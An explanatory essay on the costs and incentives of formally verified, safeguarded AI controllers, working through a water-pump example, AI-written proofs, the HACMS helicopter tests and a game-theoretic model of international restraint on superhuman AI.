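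Outside assessors have weaknesses too. The company under review usually chooses and pays them, so a lenient assessor may win more work. Few people understand both neural network verification and water engineering, and an assessor who uses the same tools as the developer can miss the same faults. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reported more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market but noted that independent providers were a relatively small part of it. The Commons committee also named the lack of independent verification of safety claims as a gap.

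Anyone can check a certificate by rerunning a small checker, and the result does not depend on who paid for the check. A regulator could do this itself, or require two checkers written by different teams, at little cost. The assessor's time is therefore better spent examining the fire brigade's report, the wear on the pump and the capacity of the hospital's reserve. An assessor who only reran the checker would have confirmed the bound of 8.86 × 10⁻⁶ and let the town switch on a controller with eleven times the permitted risk.

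## What assurance costs and whether it can compete

Once the hospital has its reserve tank, the neural network may run the pump, but the water company still has to decide whether it is worth the money. Suppose the old controller is safe but wastes electricity. A neural network with no safeguards would save £30,000 a year. The safeguarded one would save only £24,000, because it keeps more water in the tank, and pumping into a fuller tank takes more power. The company expects these costs:

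| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Modelling and specification | £40,000 |
| Proof | £50,000 |
| Independent assessment and approval | £25,000 |
| Lost performance | £6,000 a year |
| Checking the proof again after changes | £5,000 a year |
| Delay | £19,000 for each year of waiting |

The first three items cost £115,000. The network then brings in £24,000 a year, of which £5,000 goes on new checks, so it pays for itself in about six years. If AI cut the cost of the proof to £5,000, the network would pay for itself in less than four years. A free proof would save only three more months, because the model, specification and assessor would still cost £65,000.

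Reuse makes a bigger difference. If the company has 50 similar tanks and spends £3,000 on each to measure local demand and pump wear, the whole project costs £265,000, or £5,300 a tank. Each tank then repays its share in under four months. But a mistake in the shared model affects all 50 towns.

Real figures exist for most of these burdens, but they come from very different projects. Chakraborty and colleagues spent ten weeks on the dressing robot's requirements. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) calculates in *Prediction* that the proof of the seL4 kernel took half a person-day per line of code. The US Food and Drug Administration charged about $540,000 in fiscal year 2025 to review a standard application for a high-risk medical device. Borquez and Fisac's racing car took at least a quarter longer to finish a lap with its cautious filter. The aviation standard for machine learning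 slipped by about six months in 2026, delaying any manufacturer that was waiting for it.

### What the money buys

The safeguarded network looks like a poor investment compared with the one without safeguards. It earns £11,000 less a year, and the initial £115,000, spread over ten years, adds another £11,500 a year. If a long water shortage costs £1 million, the safeguards are worth buying only if they cut the yearly chance of one by more than 2.25 percentage points. A badly trained network might well be that dangerous, but a company that has run one for three years without trouble will find this hard to believe.

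The comparison changes if the regulator refuses to let an unassured network run the pump. The only alternative is then the old controller, which the safeguarded network beats after six years. Ammann expects weak assurance to harm society both by failing to prevent security incidents and by deterring people from adopting useful AI systems.

She also hopes that guarantees will let AI work where a person now has to approve every step. If the water company could save £150,000 a year by not staffing its control room at night, that would add £3,000 a year for each of the 50 tanks. It could not save the whole amount, though, because somebody must still answer the alarms and be able to run the pumps if the regulator withdraws approval.

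### What AI has done to the price of proof

Kleppmann argues that, for most software, bugs used to cost less than the proofs that would have prevented them. For *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development*, Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experienced users of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny automates much of the work, but such tools still take so much effort that few companies use them.

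That effort has fallen quickly. Bursuc and colleagues reported in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025) that language models' success rate at verifying Dafny programs had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. When the models had to write the programs as well, they succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny and 27% of those in Lean, where less of the proof is automatic. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the models of late 2025 "crossed a threshold with respect to formal proof".

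Benchmark problems are tidier than real software, which keeps changing and often has an ambiguous specification, so results from real projects are more informative. In *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure*, the verification company Galois asks for tests that include both difficulties.

The largest project so far is a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the AI model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and, in the process, found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the proofs at 180 million lines, about 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof. The two lengths are not directly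 comparable, because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas a library can have all its security properties and still return wrong results.

A mathematical proof gives an idea of what formal proofs written by AI cost. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a team of AI agents wrote a complete Lean proof of that theorem in just under two weeks, producing about six billion tokens, the fragments of text in which language models write. The agents used an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, which costs $50 per million output tokens according to the software developer Willison. At that price the output would cost about $300,000, or about $240,000 at the price of the newer Fable 5.2. Neither figure includes the cost of the text that the agents read or the wages of the people who set them up.

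OpenAI verified its 166-page paper in Lean in 17 hours. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, the mathematician Cook estimates how long this would have taken with older methods. He starts from a 2005 estimate of 40 hours per page of an undergraduate textbook and supposes that a page of research takes 20 times as long, which gives 132,800 hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, but even without it the work would take 6,640 hours, more than three years for one person. The 17 hours are elapsed time and don't include the cost of computing.

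Some engineers now find that proofs save them work. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a formal-methods specialist who directs many AI agents. He could not rely on so much AI-written code without a checker to reject the faulty parts, so he no longer sees verification as extra work. The paper does not claim that others would get the same results, and few people have his training.

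Galois' *High Voltage* announces a plan to attempt, with the company Math, Inc., to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, a program that encrypts internet connections, as they stand in the Linux kernel. Nobody wrote this code with proof in mind. At seL4's rate, verifying it would take 600 person-days.

All these examples concern code or mathematics. There has been no comparable breakthrough in verifying neural controllers of physical equipment, and the tools for closed-loop proofs solved hardly any new problems in 2026. AI may still make these proofs cheaper, since an AI agent has already written one of the best network verifiers. But a company budgeting for a proof about its pump should not assume it will cost as little as a proof about a software library. A proof that the controller's code is correct cannot replace the proof about the pump, because a controller with flawless code can still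 empty the tank.

### Whether the expense moves to the specification

In the tank's budget, the model, the specification and the assessment account for 57% of the initial cost. If only the cost of the proof changes, falling to £5,000, their share rises to 93%.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) also write, in *The proof is in the spec*, that as proofs get cheaper, the difficulty lies in modelling the system and choosing the right assumptions. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells this kind of work, which gives them an interest in making that claim. They add that engineers can use a finished model to generate tests and code even if they never complete a proof, a benefit that the tank's budget leaves out.

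In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents produced a large collection of verified programs, but one of them, an encoder for the encryption scheme FrodoKEM, had a defect because its specification did not match the published standard. Standard test data, trials with other software and human reviews caught mistakes that the proofs could not. The paper proposes that standards bodies publish formal specifications alongside their text, so that each team no longer has to translate the standard for itself. This would work for encryption and perhaps for parts of a traffic code, but not for local requirements such as a particular town's water demand.

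Stating a claim formally can take experts a long time even when they agree on it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes an earlier project in which a team of mathematicians took a month to state one theorem in Lean.

AI can also reduce the work of writing specifications. *Specula* (2026) presents a system in which AI agents write specifications of system software and check the code against them without human help. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) tested a tool on seven master's students with six weeks' experience of Dafny. With the tool, the students completed 18 of 21 tasks. But each task came with tests that only a correct specification could pass, so somebody had already decided what the program should do.

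For physical equipment, that decision is often the expensive part. Somebody has to ask the fire brigade how long a surge lasts, measure the wear on the pump, and get the town to agree on a risk limit. AI can prepare the questions and process the measurements, but it can't shorten the time the pump takes to wear.

Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025) opens by remarking that some things are difficult and others "merely expensive". Much proof work has turned out to be merely expensive, and AI has made it cheaper. Specifying good advice, or careful driving at an icy junction, is difficult because people do not agree on what the specification should contain.

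Nobody yet knows how much of the expense has moved. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) notes that software engineers lack measures of specification effort as good as those for code. A project could help fill this gap by recording its hours separately for the model, the formulas, the proof and the review.

### What verified software withstood

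The best evidence that such spending can be worthwhile comes from HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme that DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran from 2012 to 2017. One of its test vehicles was Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. When the programme began, a team of professional attackers could easily take control of the helicopter.

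The engineers used seL4 to keep programs on the aircraft's mission computer in separate compartments, so that a fault in one could not spread to the others. They did not verify the whole aircraft. In 2015 the attackers got six weeks and access to the compartment with the camera software, but they could not break out of it. In a test flight in February 2017, attacks from rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick compromised some of the helicopter's subsystems but did not affect its flight, and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

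HACMS kept costs down by reusing a kernel whose proof others had already paid for, and by guaranteeing the parts of the system that limited the damage the rest could cause. Both methods also apply to AI controllers. A verified shield around an unverified neural network, for example, limits the damage the network can cause.

HACMS supports the claim that verified code can withstand skilled attackers, though six weeks of failed attacks cannot show that no attack would succeed. The attacks were aimed at software, so HACMS provides little evidence about guarantees that depend on a model of the physical world. A verified kernel would not have helped if the engineers had misjudged the wind or the helicopter's weight.

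Verified software has not become common despite its successes. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points to three barriers: the right tools may not exist, using them may cost too much, and people may not adopt the finished code. Advanced AI will probably help most with the first two.

In ARIA's November 2025 interview, Dalrymple said that AI might make work like that of HACMS faster and cheaper. He proposed a formally verified firewall as the next demonstration. Power grids and water systems used to send commands over dedicated wires, but many now send them over the internet, where attackers can reach them. For the tank, such a firewall would stop an outsider from sending false commands to the pump. It would complement the certificate, which holds only if the commands come from the controller.

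### Applications: targets and measured gains

ARIA's application teams have worked on energy, driving, telecoms and the supply of medicines. HASH's interviews with supply chain workers can show where shortages and waste arise, but not how much a safeguarded system would save. Measuring the savings requires a trial that compares the system with the existing way of working.

The programme's large sums are targets, not savings that any organisation has measured. In 2024, Dalrymple wanted a demonstration in a field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds at present value. Ammann now looks for applications worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year once mature. The two targets are similar in size, since £300 million a year for ever is worth about £5.6 billion today at an interest rate of 5.33%.

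Dalrymple hopes that certified controllers could outperform uncertified ones. This is possible because training seldom finds the best controller, and a safety rule can improve the result by steering training away from actions that end in failure. However, the best possible certified controller cannot beat the best possible controller on the same score, since an uncertified project could have used any certified controller too.

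Malik's shield improved the power grid controller's score, but the racing car's filter slowed the car. Both experiments tested runtime safeguards in simulation, so neither compared a fully certified controller with an equally well-funded uncertified one.

A fair contest would give both teams the same equipment, computing budget and goal, and would count the cost of failures, including those under conditions neither team expected. If the score covered only electricity costs on ordinary days, the tank's safeguarded network would lose by £6,000 a year, and the score would leave out what the extra spending had bought.

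### The two-player model of 2024

In his original plan, Dalrymple also hoped that rival countries would agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees, until it was safe to lift the restriction. The plan includes a game-theoretic model of when such an agreement would be rational.

Suppose the restriction lasts T years. During that time, safeguarded AI yields a share α₀ of the value that unrestricted AI would have yielded. Afterwards the players get the full value. A pound next year is worth γ pounds today, so if the yearly value is constant, the years after the restriction account for γᵀ of the total. The share of the total value that the players retain is therefore

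α = γᵀ + (1 − γᵀ)α₀

At an interest rate of 5.33%, γ is 1/1.0533. With T = 10 and α₀ = 16.9%, the figures in the appendix to Dalrymple's plan, γᵀ is 0.595 and

α = 0.595 + 0.405 × 0.169 ≈ 0.66

The players retain about 66% of the value overall, although they give up 83% in each of the first ten years. The plan's main figure uses an α₀ of 20% rather than 16.9% for the ten-year scenario, which raises α only to 68%.

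Whether 66% is enough depends on the alternative. Suppose each country either restricts its AI or races ahead. Every country that races has an even chance of causing an accident that leaves both with nothing. A country that restricts its AI while the other races also ends up with nothing, because its rival dominates it. If unrestricted AI is worth 1 to a country, its expected payoffs are:

| | The other restricts | The other races |
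|---|---|---|
| Restrict | α | 0 |
| Race | 1/2 | 1/4 |

If α is below 25%, the game is a deadlock. Both countries do better when both race than when both restrict their AI, so they have no reason to agree to a joint restriction. Between 25% and 50%, it is a prisoner's dilemma. Both would gain from a joint restriction, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. Above 50%, it is a stag hunt, in which each country does best to restrict if it expects the other to restrict, and to race if it expects the other to race. Dalrymple's own boundaries are almost the same, at about 26% and 50%.

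| Scenario | Years T | α₀ | Retained value α | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people believed in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 23% | Deadlock |
| What they would believe after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 54% | Stag hunt |
| What would then be true | 10 | 20% | 68% | Stag hunt |
| Dalrymple's limits for T and α₀ | 15 | 5% | 49% | Prisoner's dilemma |

Dalrymple described the goal as less than 15 years of restriction and more than 5% of the value. The last row shows that a programme can come very close to both limits and still fail to create a stag hunt. With 15 years of restriction, α₀ would have to be about 8% to create one.

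Even in a stag hunt, the countries need to trust each other. If a country thinks the other will restrict its AI with probability q, then restricting is worth qα and racing is worth q/2 + (1 − q)/4. Restricting is the better choice only if

q ≥ 0.25 / (α − 0.25)

Each country has to be about 61% sure of the other when α is 66%, and 87% sure when α is 54%. Inspections that reveal cheating could therefore matter as much as better technology.

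### Testing the assumptions

The model's result depends little on whether safeguarded AI is competitive. If safeguarded AI earned nothing for ten years, α would still be 59%, enough for a stag hunt. The interest rate matters more, because most of the retained value comes from the time after the restriction. At 10%, typical of what a private investor might expect, an α₀ of 16.9% gives an α of 49%, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The plan's other value for α₀, 20%, gives an α of 51% and a stag hunt, so at this interest rate the discrepancy between the plan's figure and its appendix changes which game the countries are playing.

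The players must also believe that the restriction will end. If they think there is a 50% chance that nobody ever makes superhuman AI safe to release, the retained value falls from 66% to about 42%, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

The assumption of even odds of an accident matters most. Suppose instead that each racing country has only a 10% chance of causing one. A country that races alone can expect a payoff of 0.9, and if both race, each can expect 0.81. An agreement that retains 66% of the value gives each country 0.66, so both do better by racing and the game is a deadlock. At a 20% chance, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and it becomes a stag hunt only above about 34%. Countries act on the odds they believe in, so a government that thinks the danger is small won't sign, even if the true chance is 50% and the technology has improved as planned.

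The model also has only two players. If ten developers had to restrict their AI and each independently had a 90% chance of complying, the chance that the other nine all complied would be only 39% for any one developer. In the model, AI also has the same value every year. If its value grows, more of it comes after the restriction, so a country loses less by waiting. But if the first country to gain a lead keeps it for good, the early years are worth far more than in the formula.

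### Would anyone accept a 95% loss?

Critics object that no company or country would spend more than a decade using an AI system that retains just over 5% of the value of unrestricted AI. A company's investors could move their money to a rival long before the restriction ended, and a government might face three elections before then.

One reply, from Dalrymple's model, is that the loss is temporary. A 13-year restriction with an α₀ of 6% retains 54% of the total value, and the alternative is a race with even odds of disaster. The arithmetic is right, but it shows only that a patient player who believes in the danger should accept the loss. Many of the people who would have to accept it are impatient or do not believe in the danger. A higher α₀, such as 20% or 50%, would make their decision easier, even though it changes α less than a shorter restriction would.

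The case is even weaker now that Ammann considers a timely international agreement less likely. Her programme instead emphasises resilience, which doesn't require all the players to act together. A country that protects its water systems with verified software benefits whether or not its rivals restrict their AI. The programme's work is therefore useful without the stag hunt, but the programme loses the mechanism that was meant to keep unsafeguarded superhuman AI out of use.

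### One regulated sector or all of AI

A water company compares a safeguarded controller with the alternatives it can legally install. If the law excludes unassured neural networks, the controller only has to beat an old pump program, and reuse across 50 tanks makes that easy. Aircraft and insulin pump makers are in a similar position because they already have to pay for assurance.

The α₀ in Dalrymple's model is a much harder test, because it compares safeguarded AI with everything that unrestricted AI could do. Suppose people can write adequate specifications for fields that account for 20% of AI's value, and safeguarded systems keep 80% of the value in those fields. Then α₀ is 16%, however good the controllers for pipes and power lines are. Raising it much further requires specifications for new kinds of work. Software is the most promising candidate, because AI agents write much of it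 and the effort needed for proof has fallen most there. Personal advice and office work are much less promising.

α₀ can also fall even if every safeguarded controller works as well as before. If the value of AI doubles in the fields without specifications and stays the same in the others, α₀ falls from 16% to about 9%.
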